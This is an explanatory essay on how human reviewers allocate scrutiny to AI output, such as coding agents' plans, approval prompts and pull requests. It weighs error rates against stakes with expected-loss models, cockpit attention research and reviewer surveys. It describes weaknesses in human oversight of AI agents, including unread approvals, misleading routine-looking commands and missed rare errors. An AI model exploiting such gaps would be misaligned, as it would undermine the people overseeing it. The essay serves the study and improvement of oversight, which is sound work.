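# Do Human Reviewers Check AI Output Where Errors Are Likely or Where the Stakes Feel High?

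## What is being compared: scrutiny, error rates and stakes

Human review of AI output means that a person looks over what an AI system has produced (a program, a summary, a medical note, a command it is about to run) before anyone relies on it. Much of AI governance depends on this review. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules assume reviewers have the capacity to scrutinize what they approve. Often they don't. AI systems write faster than people read, so reviewers read some outputs closely, skim others and approve the rest without reading them, often without having decided to. It therefore matters whether the outputs they read closely are the ones that need it.

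A developer might ask a coding agent to move a shop's customer records to a new database. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent first proposes a plan, which the developer reads carefully, removing one step and asking for a backup before another. Before running each command, the agent shows an *approval prompt*, a request for permission to take one action. Over the next hour, the developer approves forty of these without reading them. Finally, the agent submits its code as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a code base that someone should review before merging.

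The developer is fictional, but many real ones seem to work this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission requests, which can number in the hundreds per day. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the setting that produced so many requests, which asked for approval of every file write and every shell command. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who put a lot of work into plans and rarely watched the agent carry them out. "I just look at the plan," one of them said. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, so the sample is narrow. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) found that developers discussing their work on Reddit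 also concentrated their effort on planning.

Reviewers who read an AI's plan but skip its commands may be making a sensible choice, because a mistake in the plan spoils everything after it and most of the commands do things like list the contents of a folder. But skipping the commands may also be disastrous if one of them deletes the old records before anyone has checked the new ones. Telling these situations apart requires separating scrutiny, error rates and stakes, which everyday talk about "careful review" treats as one thing.

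### Scrutiny, errors and stakes

*Scrutiny* is the effort a reviewer spends on one output. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they measure time, gaze, tests run, comments or rejections instead, and each of these can mislead. The gap between 39% and 3%, for example, may not reflect a difference in scrutiny. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and may read a command in full and still approve it, since most commands are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

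*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies it reviewed measured reliance, and many inferred the other two from it. That inference is shaky, because people can doubt an answer and still use it, or check an answer and miss the error.

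The *error rate* is the share of outputs of a given kind that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. *Stakes* are the harm an undetected error would cause. A reviewer deciding what to read can't see either one and has only *felt stakes*, meaning how consequential the output seems. Felt stakes depend partly on *salience*, which is how strongly something draws attention through its appearance, labels or alarming subject matter.

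Felt and real stakes often match. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed approved every line of "serious" code, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes built for a demonstration, and both choices seem reasonable. But felt and real stakes can also differ. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of agents damaging people's files, gives the example of the prompt `python3 setup.py`. It looks like routine installation, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. The opposite mismatch, a frightening label on a harmless item, does less harm per item but uses up reviewing time.

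Blanchard and colleagues found that none of the studies in their review had varied the subject matter within one design to test whether people look harder at content they recognize as high-stakes.

Looking is not the same as finding. The *catch rate* is the share of the errors in front of a reviewer that the reviewer detects. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, and also objected to 10% of the correct outputs. The second number matters because a reviewer can push the catch rate up just by objecting to more things. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a problem in signal detection and measures a reviewer's sensitivity as

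d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where H is the catch rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who rejects nine outputs in ten regardless of content catches 90% of the errors and has a d′ of zero. The *EduPanel* experts come out at about 1.1, so they could tell good from bad to a fair degree while still missing more than half of the bad. The same framework has a place for stakes: the costlier a miss is relative to a false alarm, the less evidence a reviewer should need before objecting.

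### What one review is worth

*Expected loss* is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, combines an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences.

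Reviewers who check only where errors are likely may look at outputs whose errors hardly matter, and those who check only where the stakes are high may look at outputs that are almost always right. Neither approach accounts for whether the reviewer would spot the error.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) works out when a review pays. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if the error stands, c the cost of the review, and r the probability that an error remains afterwards. Accepting the output at once costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is the better choice when (p − r)L is greater than c. Now suppose the reviewer catches a share k of errors and introduces none. Then r = p(1 − k), and the condition becomes

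p × k × L > c

A review is worth the probability of an error, times the chance that the review catches it, times the harm averted. A reviewer with limited time does best to start with the outputs where this value is highest relative to the time the review takes.

In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 outputs, reviewers have time to check 150. For now, we assume that every review takes the same amount of time and catches any error in the output.

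| Group | Outputs | Error rate | Loss per error | Errors | Expected loss, whole group | Expected loss per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.50 |
| B | 50 | 10% | 50 | 5 | 250 | 5.00 |
| C | 250 | 12% | 5 | 30 | 150 | 0.60 |
| D | 600 | 1% | 5 | 6 | 30 | 0.05 |

There are 42 errors, which would cost 480 if nobody reviewed anything. The reviewer can spend the 150 reviews in several ways.

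| How the reviewer chooses | Errors found | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| By stakes: all of A and B | 6 | 300 |
| By error rate: 150 from C | 18 | 90 |
| By expected loss: all of B, then 100 from C | 17 | 310 |
| At random | about 6 | 72 |
| By felt stakes, when half of B looks routine | about 5 | about 184 |

Review by error rate finds three times as many errors as review by stakes but averts less than a third of the loss, so a manager who counted errors found would pick the worse policy. Review by stakes comes within 10 points of the best possible result because it covers all of group B, even though it devotes two thirds of its effort to group A, where 99 outputs in 100 are fine. Neither half-rule is better in general. If B's error rate had been 1%, like A's, review by stakes would have averted only 75, while review by error rate would still have averted 90.

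Perfect detection is the least realistic assumption here. If errors in group B are hard to see, reviewing a B item is worth 5 times the catch rate. Reviewing a group C item is worth 0.60, so the reviewer does better in C once the catch rate in B drops below 12%. A catch rate near that level is plausible, since paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in a trial that Anthropic commissioned.

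Which outputs are worth reviewing also depends on how much effort review takes. Suppose reviewers catch every error, but each review takes effort worth 1 unit. Then a high-stakes output is worth reviewing if it is less than 98% likely to be correct, and a low-stakes one only if it is less than 80% likely. High-stakes Group B, at 90%, should therefore be reviewed, but low-stakes Group C, at 88%, should not, even though it is wrong more often. A single confidence threshold for all outputs would lead to the wrong decision for at least one of these groups.

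Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar threshold from the reviewer's time, using a model from search theory. If finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and undoing the damage from a missed one takes ten hours, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. If undoing the damage takes a hundred hours, the threshold drops to about 0.08%. Stakes that are actually higher therefore justify checking work that is already very reliable.

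Another factor is whether anyone can correct the errors that review finds. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate review value by multiplying the risk of error by its impact and by how readily the available evidence allows a correction, then dividing by cost. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but the evidence could repair about 43 of those selected by risk and about 102 of those selected by review value. The benchmark used artificial errors and fixed repair rules, with no human reviewers, so it supports the logic of the ranking more than the size of the gain. Ranking by review value also never selected an answer that overstated the scope of a finding, because such answers score low on ease of repair. A reasonable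 formula thus created a *blind spot*, a class of outputs that contains errors but is seldom reviewed.

### When felt stakes mislead

In the last row of the second table, the queue is the same except that half of group B, 25 outputs, now looks routine, as `python3 setup.py` does. The reviewer still tries to review by stakes, so they check all of A and the 25 outputs in B that look important, then spread the 25 spare reviews at random over the remaining 875 outputs. The loss averted falls from 300 to about 184.

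Those 25 outputs are 2.5% of the queue and account for 125 of the 480 units of expected loss. Each has about a 3% chance of getting one of the spare reviews. If all of B looked routine, the same policy would avert about 74 units, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

Prioritizing by stakes can therefore be sound, and in this queue it is nearly optimal as long as the reviewer judges the stakes correctly. It does harm when the felt stakes differ from the real ones, especially if the misjudged outputs also have a high error rate. Checking the items that feel important more carefully doesn't catch errors in the rest. The numbers here are invented, so estimating how far felt and real stakes differ in practice would require real data.

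### Errors that nobody looked for

The queue example unrealistically assumes that the error rate of every group is known. In real work, people mostly learn about errors in outputs that someone checked. Naito puts this in symbols. If V outputs each have a probability p of containing an error, and review detects a share d of the errors, then an institution observes and responds to Vpd errors and doesn't count the other Vp(1 − d). Poorer review lowers d, so the institution records fewer errors even though the outputs contain just as many.

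In Lijo's illustration, two analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief. One checks it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Measured by time, the second analyst did better, and only the first recorded any errors in the draft.

Selection distorts error rates as well as counts. The reviewer who took 150 outputs from group C would log 18 errors, a rate of 12%. Applied to the whole queue, that rate implies 120 errors, when there are 42. The reviewer who went by stakes would log 4% and estimate 40 errors, which is close only because of the numbers chosen for this example, and would know nothing about groups C or D. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it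 as past decisions hiding the true outcome for some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where if a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. The problem is a little less severe in AI review, because an output that someone let through usually still exists and a second person can check it later.

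Some kinds of evidence avoid this problem better than others. Experiments with planted errors are best for measuring catch rates, since the researchers know how many errors there were. But they can't measure the natural error rate, and planted errors may be easier or harder to see than real ones. Product logs record what very large numbers of people do in their own work, but they don't show whether an approval was a mistake. Companies sometimes assess harm afterwards, but this reintroduces selection bias. Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with an automated check, but it looked only at sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, so neither figure is a rate of harm for all sessions. The comparison between them is fair if the pipeline flags both kinds of session in the same way.

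Code repositories cover a longer period, so a bug fix in March can reveal an error that a reviewer missed in January, provided somebody ran into the bug and traced it back. Surveys and interviews are weak evidence about what people do, but asking reviewers is one of the few ways to learn how high the stakes feel to them.

Independent audits come closest to counting the errors that review missed. In Lijo's version, auditors examine the finished work after the worker has handed it over, without knowing whether AI was involved. Even then, the count depends on the auditor. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in AI-written medical notes, cites a vendor's study by Bergman and colleagues in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. An audit that finds no errors also needs a large sample to show that errors are rare.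 By the calculation in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, it takes about 2,995 independent items without an error to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a thousand.

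## How people divide attention: theory and older experiments

Long before people reviewed AI output, pilots and power-plant operators faced a similar problem. They have more instruments than they can watch at once, nearly every reading is fine, and missing a bad one can be disastrous. Psychologists call this kind of work *supervisory control*, in which a machine does the task while a person watches it and steps in when something goes wrong.

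One of the earliest studies raised the problem of separating error rates from stakes. In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings, and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes the psychologist Neville Moray's suggestion that the pilots may instead have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest. Nobody could settle the question because Fitts hadn't recorded the instrument readings.

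### How often an ideal observer looks

Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, began with a theorem from communication engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second (its *bandwidth*), then 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. A dial with a bandwidth of 0.5 therefore needs one look per second. Each look takes a fixed time C, plus a time K for every bit of information the observer takes in, so the share of the observer's time that the dial uses up is

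T = 2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

where A is the typical size of the dial's swings and E is the reading error the observer can tolerate. Once the shares for all the dials add up to more than 1, even a perfect observer can't keep up.

Most people who monitor a machine only need to know whether a reading has left its safe range, not to reconstruct the signal. Senders and colleagues call this check-reading. Their ideal check-reader sets a threshold by weighing the burden of looking against the harm of missing a bad reading, and looks again when the chance that the reading has gone out of range passes that threshold.

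How soon that happens depends on the last reading. Suppose it was Y, measured from the signal's average. The best guess for the value a little later is ρY, where ρ starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the reading gets older. Meanwhile the uncertainty around that guess grows to σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the signal's standard deviation. The observer should look again when

ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

where L is the safe limit and n reflects how much risk of a miss the observer accepts. To take an invented case, let the limit be two standard deviations above average, let ρ decay with a time constant of one minute, and let the acceptable risk be 1%. After an average reading, the observer can wait about 40 seconds. After a reading halfway to the limit, the wait is about 8 seconds. If a miss would be so costly that the observer accepts a risk of only 0.1%, the 40 seconds become 16. This observer responds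 to both the probability of trouble and the harm it would do, as the expected-loss rule requires.

The analogy with AI review is imperfect because a dial moves continuously, so a reading in the middle of the range is good evidence of where the dial will be over the next few seconds. One correct summary is much weaker evidence about the next one, which may cover a different document and go wrong for a different reason.

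Real observers follow this theory only in part. In Senders's first experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, and their glance rate rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44 against the predicted 2. With six dials and new participants, the slope fell to 0.61. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial version with 86 students and a modern eye tracker and got nearly the same line. On Senders's fitted line, the slowest dial gets about 0.20 looks per second, though the theory requires only 0.06, while the fastest gets about 0.47 instead of the required 0.96. The shortfall on the fast dial may not be a mistake, since an observer who can see a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks, but the slow dial still gets far more looks than it needs.

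Senders trained his six-dial participants for at least ten hours because he believed people must learn how each dial behaves before they can divide their attention sensibly. Eisma's students practised for 20 seconds on a single dial. Their very similar results suggest that people were mostly reacting to what they could see at that moment. They were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer near its threshold as at one 45 degrees away, which makes sense. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers, even when those were moving away from the threshold.

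Layout also affected how students divided their glances. The slope of glance rate against bandwidth was 1.00 when the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, but 0.44 when they were in the corners, where looking at them took longer eye movements. Layout had a smaller effect on performance. Students caught 52.9% of threshold crossings in the easiest layout and 48.1% in the hardest.

### The SEEV model

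Christopher Wickens and his collaborators combined these influences in a model of *salience, effort, expectancy and value*, or SEEV. It grew out of work with pilots, including Wickens, Goh and colleagues, in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, who had 12 pilots fly a simulator while watching for other aircraft and reading back messages. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the formula as

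P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability of attending to an "area of interest", such as one instrument. The capital letters stand for properties of the area, and the lower-case letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person looking.

In the software that Gore and colleagues describe, each event has a salience from 1, for a change that doesn't brighten the display, to 4, for repeated flashing. Effort is the angle between the current and new points of gaze, divided by 90 degrees. Expectancy is how often something happens in an area, which the analyst sets at none, low, moderate or high. An area's value is the importance of each task multiplied by the area's relevance to it, summed over tasks. For example, if the front window has a relevance of 0.6 to avoiding a collision, which has an importance of 0.8, and a relevance of 0.1 to holding speed and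 heading, which has an importance of 0.2, the window's value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The terms carry over to AI review fairly naturally.

| Term | In a cockpit | In AI review | Place in the expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | A flashing warning | A failed test, an alarming command, clumsy wording | None, unless the cue tracks errors |
| Effort | How far the eyes must move | Opening the source, running the code | The cost of the review |
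| Expectancy | How often the instrument changes | The believed error rate | The probability of error, if the belief is right |
| Value | Importance of the tasks the instrument serves | The stakes as the reviewer feels them | The loss from an error, if the reviewer judges it correctly |

Salience is the SEEV term that most clearly makes attention depart from the expected-loss rule. Some salient cues are informative, such as a failed test, but a silent error produces no cue. Effort belongs in the rule because a review has to be worth the time it takes, but giving effort too much weight leads a reviewer to skip a ten-minute check that would prevent an hour of damage on average. Expectancy and value distort attention only when the reviewer's beliefs are wrong. SEEV has no term for the catch rate, so it doesn't lower the predicted attention to outputs whose errors a reviewer wouldn't recognize.

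A less obvious mismatch is that SEEV also adds expectancy and value, while expected loss multiplies probability by harm. If expectancy and value each have a weight of 1 and the other terms are ignored, an output with an expectancy of 1 and a value of 0 scores 1, the same as an output with 0.5 on each. Under the expected-loss rule, the first output isn't worth any attention because its errors do no harm. Adding the terms also directs attention to high-stakes outputs that are almost never wrong, like group A in the hypothetical queue of 1,000 outputs.

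The evidence is mixed on whether people add probability and reward or multiply them. Stankevich and Geng found in 2014 that people detected a target faster when it appeared on the likelier side and when it carried a larger reward, and that the two advantages added up. Milstein and Dorris had found in 2007 that the time people took to start an eye movement tracked the product of probability and reward better than either one alone. *Gazing at Rewards* (2025) reports that people searching for several kinds of target worth different amounts looked toward regions with a higher average reward and earned close to what an optimal searcher would. So people can come close to the right allocation when they know what each target is worth, but a reviewer of AI output has to guess both the stakes and the error rate.

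SEEV has been good at predicting where pilots look in the cockpit. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, report that it predicted more than 90% of the variance in how light-aircraft pilots divided their looking time, and 75% in an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. But pilots spend years learning which instruments change often and which ones matter. Expectancy and value guide them well in large part because of that training, and most people who review AI output have had no comparable training.

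The terms are also hard to separate. Eisma and colleagues note that faster dials are more salient, and that people may also consider them more important. Similarly, a long code change looks riskier, seems more consequential and takes more work to check.

### Complacency, and whether missing a failure proves it

The best-known evidence that reliable automation makes people less attentive comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions, and they were supposed to step in when the system missed one. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%, while for others the share switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the constant system detected about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared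 with about 82% for people with the changing one.

The researchers called this automation-induced complacency. They compared steady with changing reliability, so the experiment provides less evidence about the effect of high reliability than the usual summary suggests. Competing work also mattered, because participants whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. This is a concern for AI review, since few people have checking as their only job.

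Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone who checks instruments at the optimal rate will still miss some events, because they can look at only one thing at a time. If the optimal rate for a gauge is once every 40 seconds and a fault shows for 10 seconds, someone who checks at that rate will miss the fault three times in four. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate and show that the person checked less often.

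*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models the best sampling strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. Under its cost function, that strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The paper also applies the model to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which fits the complacency account, but they became more efficient over time, which doesn't.

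The objection matters a great deal for AI. If a model makes fewer errors, a sensible reviewer should often check it less. Lijo works out how much less, using the search model that gave a break-even error rate of about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time is

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

where q is the share of drafts with a defect, q† is the break-even rate, and κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. With κ at five minutes, a tenfold drop in the error rate justifies about 11.5 minutes less checking per draft. As long as q stays above q†, the share of drafts that go out with an undetected defect stays at 0.85%, because the reviewer uses every improvement in the model to save time. An observer who saw only the shrinking checks might call this reviewer complacent, and would be mistaken.

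The name properly applies to a belief that the error rate is lower than it is. In the same model, a reviewer who underestimates the rate by a factor of ten spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but lets through ten times as many defects and loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the consequences. A reviewer who overestimates the rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. These results assume that the true rate is high enough for both reviewers to do some checking, and they come from a model of rational checking, not from observations of people. Still, the larger loss from underestimating is a good reason to err towards suspicion.

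A run of successes is weak evidence for trusting a system. If a reviewer carefully checks 20 outputs and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. A reviewer who only glanced at those 20 has learned even less, since every error they missed counted as a success. Checking less can therefore make the system seem more reliable than it is, which can lead reviewers to keep checking less.

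Drawing on research on complacency, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians who review AI output may become less vigilant if models rarely err, but it offers no new data on whether they do. The aviation findings make this plausible, but a pilot may have seconds to notice a fault, while a clinician can take as long as they like to read a finished note.

### Automation bias and accountability

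Complacency means looking too little. *Automation bias* is the broader tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own judgment, even when contrary evidence is plainly visible. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flight task, some with an aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments contradicted it.

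The students had little reason to follow the aid without checking it, because they had been told that the other instruments were fully reliable, and reading them took only a glance. Following an aid that is usually right can be more sensible when checking it takes a lot of work, as with AI output whose errors take an hour to find.

In 2000 the same researchers tested whether accountability reduces the bias. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed bad advice less often. Students held accountable for other parts of the task didn't show this benefit. In SEEV's terms, accountability seems to raise the value of whatever a person has to answer for. A company that holds its reviewers accountable for speed therefore shouldn't expect them to check more carefully.

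### Rare errors are easier to miss

When errors are rare, reviewers may miss them even in output they look at. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When 10% did, they missed 16%, and when 1% did, they missed 30%. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

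The reason seems to be mainly that people change how readily they say "yes". In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for rare targets missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms, which indicates a shift in the threshold for objecting more than a loss of the ability to tell targets from clutter. Such a shift can be rational. An ideal observer objects when the evidence favours "error" over "no error" by more than

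((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

where p is the share of items with an error. With equal costs, this threshold is 1 when half the items are bad and 99 when one in a hundred is. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold goes back to 1. So a reviewer who becomes harder to alarm as errors become rarer is making a mistake only if the threshold rises further than the stakes allow.

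Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of the misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no" quickly. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that with harder, more realistic images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Reviewing a long document is probably more like the harder task.

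Evidence from cockpits points the same way, though it concerns surprise rather than prevalence itself. Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, but 23% when something else had already gone wrong. Part of this gap may come from a type of navigation display that drew pilots' eyes downward and was more common in the first-surprise studies. Pilots missed 41% of events inside the cockpit in both cases, which Wickens and colleagues found puzzling.

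A version of SEEV adapted to predict misses also underestimated how often people miss a complete surprise. One explanation the authors offer is that never having seen a failure differs in kind from having seen a few. If that is right, a reviewer who has never caught an AI system inventing a source may be much worse at noticing an invented source than one who has caught it once.

Reviewing a reliable system can be less productive than its error rate alone would suggest, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. If reviewers caught errors in AI output at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, a drop in error rate from 50% to 1% would make a review about 66 times less likely to catch an error, compared with 50 times if the catch rate stayed the same. A serious error in a reliable system would be more likely to get past the reviewer.

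### Why it is hard to learn where AI fails

Of the four terms in SEEV, only expectancy ought to improve with experience, and with human colleagues it usually does. Someone who can do a difficult calculation can almost certainly do an easy one, so a reviewer can learn a lot about a colleague from a few observations. AI systems are less regular. A model may solve a problem that few people could and then miscopy a number from a table, so a reviewer who judges it as they would a person will look for errors in the wrong places.

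Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples of how people who had seen an answer to one question revised their beliefs about whether the same respondent would answer another correctly. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would have trusted them with, because good answers had persuaded people to rely on the models for questions where they failed.

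Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found a related error in experiments on how people learn about AI. Participants took a failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that the system was bad in general, and a success on a hard task as strong evidence that it was good. Both inferences are unreliable for AI, and they can lead people to check too much after a silly mistake and too little after an impressive success.

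The answer itself can also mislead people. In work that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people estimated how likely a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions were to be correct. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so length acted as a salient cue that carried no information about errors.

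Consultants seem to have had the same trouble in real work. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants an ordinary-looking task, chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with the model finished faster than those without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, but Lijo points out that even consultants who knew its true error rate might have checked very little if they thought the stakes of an experiment were low. The data don't distinguish between these two explanations. Researchers could test them by varying the stakes or by telling participants how often the model was wrong.

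All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models make far fewer errors on such questions, but the remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to predict. Reviewers see fewer failures to learn from, and each new model can fail in different places, so some of what they learned from the last one may no longer apply.

### Predictions for AI review

If the older research carries over, reviewers' scrutiny should fall after a run of outputs with no visible problems, even when the error rate hasn't changed. A researcher could test this by raising the error rate partway through without telling the reviewers. Reviewers who respond only to problems they notice should start checking more only if the new errors are obvious, while those who track the real rate should check more either way.

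Visible cues should also affect how closely reviewers check. Reviewers will probably spend more effort on a clumsy paragraph than on a polished one, and more on an alarming command than on a routine one, even when both contain the same error.

The riskiest prediction is that the effort of checking matters as much as the stakes. SEEV doesn't imply this, because it doesn't specify how much weight each factor gets. Just rearranging the dials on a single screen changed where Eisma's students looked, which supports the prediction, but neither Eisma and colleagues nor Senders varied how much each dial mattered. A fair test would vary both effort and stakes in the same task, for example by putting the source one click away for some reviewers and telling others that an error would harm a patient.

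## Do higher stakes bring better checking? Surveys and experiments

People who review AI output generally report checking it more carefully when a mistake would be costly. But experiments that raise the stakes have so far provided little evidence that reviewers catch more errors as a result.

### What reviewers say

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 pull requests written largely by AI. It asked how likely they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the project's automated checks. Each reviewer answered once for changes written by people and once for changes written by AI. The table gives the share who chose "likely" or "very likely".

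| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring said to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency (code that runs in parallel) | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

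We would expect these answers whether people review by stakes or by error rate, since security and concurrency code is hard to get right and errors in it can do serious harm.

The row for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) is more informative. A broken refactoring does the same harm whoever wrote it, so the drop from 52% to 20% probably reflects a belief that AI gets this kind of change wrong more often. The true drop may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and its wording put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

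Most reviewers would accept new tests from an AI without asking for more. One respondent stopped skimming such tests after finding that they often missed important cases "while making coverage look perfect". A bad test does no damage by itself, but it can let later errors through, so the stakes may be higher than they seem to reviewers.

Reviewers' most common reason for putting off or skipping an AI-written pull request is a vague or generic description, which 65% selected. Fewer (51%) selected missing tests for a change in behaviour, and the same share selected a very large change that the author hadn't split up. Only 13% would close a newcomer's pull request that looked like unedited AI output. If they suspected a newcomer of a careless AI submission, 56% would first ask the newcomer to show that he or she understood the change.

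Reviewers also put more effort into reviewing work by authors who seem to have made an effort. Of 128 usable answers on this subject, 57% described such reciprocity, and 45% described auditing code that showed little human work, with less explanation and mentoring. An author's effort may indicate how likely errors are, but not how high the stakes are. These audits might even catch more errors than friendlier reviews.

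The companion paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), covers the evidence that reviewers want before they approve a change. Its sample matches the first paper's in every reported detail, so the two papers almost certainly draw on the same survey and don't independently confirm each other. For human-written code, reviewers most often wanted tests that covered the risky behaviour (41%, against 24% for AI-written code). For AI-written code, they most often wanted to be able to reason through all the critical cases themselves (55%, against 29% for human-written code).

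Rahman and colleagues also asked what reviewers do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time. For AI-written code, 44% would block approval, compared with 19% for human-written code. Only 5.5% would approve the AI's change and note the uncertainty, compared with 20% for human-written code.

These stricter standards didn't come with more kinds of checking. Reviewers selected an average of 2.9 ways to verify difficult logic in AI-written code and 3.0 in human-written code. When they ranked where their review time goes, they put running the code higher for AI-written code and reading the description lower. The rankings don't show whether they spend more time in total.

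### Fear of consequences and trust in the AI

Office workers give similar reasons for checking. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people who used it at work at least once a week. Respondents reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. This included setting goals and improving prompts as well as checking, and 114 people described comparing an answer with outside sources.

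Fear of a bad outcome was the most common motive for thinking critically, mentioned by 116 people. One used ChatGPT to write training records for a pharmacist's professional review and double-checked them because "I might have to face suspension". This person feared harm to themselves, which may not match the harm an error would do to others. Fifty-five people hadn't thought critically because the task seemed trivial, such as summarizing meeting minutes, and 83 hadn't because they trusted or relied on the AI.

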